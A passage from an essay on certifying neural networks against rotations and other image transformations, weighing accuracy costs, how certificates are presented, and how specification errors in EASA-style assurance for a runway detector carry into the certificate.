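A certificate remains valid when someone invents a better attack. It becomes invalid when the manufacturer retrains the network, and may also become invalid if the processor changes. For a single parameter, such as a rotation angle, a better attack would find few failures that a fine grid of tests had missed. The lasting guarantee is therefore most useful for combinations of many changes, which are also the hardest to certify.

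The evidence on how much certification reduces accuracy is mixed. For CIFAR-10 rotations, certified training reduced clean accuracy less than training against pixel attacks did, which supports the view that certifiability need not cause an especially large loss. Smoothing an ImageNet model against rotation reduced accuracy far more, and few operators would accept so many extra errors on ordinary pictures in return for a guarantee about unusual ones. Whether a smaller loss is worthwhile depends on how often the transformation occurs and how much harm an error would do.

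People misread certificates partly because of how they are presented. An assurance case helps because it requires the manufacturer to state the range, the camera model and the test pictures next to the certified percentage. But a pilot may still misinterpret the word "certified" in a manual. EASA lists both too much and too little trust in AI outputs among the problems regulators have to address, and only trials with users can show which of them a particular wording causes.

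The critics have a strong case against spending most of a runway detector's approval budget on proofs, because uncertainty about weather, unfamiliar runways and pilots' reactions would probably remain much larger than uncertainty about a few degrees of rotation. The defenders' case is strongest when a camera can stay at an angle the detector handles badly, the range of angles is known, and a verifier can certify the existing network without reducing its accuracy.

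### The cost of proving and the cost of specifying

Certifying small pictures is already fast. At Super-DeepG's speed on CIFAR-10, certifying 3,000 pictures against rotation would take about an hour and a half. AI is also making verifiers easier to write, as Vibecheck's second place in the 2026 competition shows.

AI-written proofs could make it easier to trust a verifier. If an AI system writes a proof that the verifier is sound, a small checking program can confirm every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. This fits a principle in EASA's September 2026 paper that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if something independent fully verifies its output, but does need it if its unverified output affects safety. Nobody seems to have measured how much time or money such proofs would save in a real approval. A soundness proof wouldn't raise the certified share, which depends on how tight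 the bounds are and how robust the network is.

Specifying what to prove takes measurement and judgment. For the runway detector, engineers have to measure how far camera mounts turn in flight, compare computed pictures with real ones, and decide what counts as a visible runway when half of it is in fog. A proof assistant can't supply this information, and any mistake in it carries over to the certificate even if the proof is flawless. The false certificates that Murray found arose in a similar way, because the running program didn't meet an assumption of a correct proof.

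A mistake in the description of the operating conditions can spread even further. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* explains that EASA expects developers to use this description to select, collect and prepare their data. If the description leaves out wet runways, the training pictures, the test pictures and the certified family will probably leave them out too, and nobody could detect the omission from the certified share.
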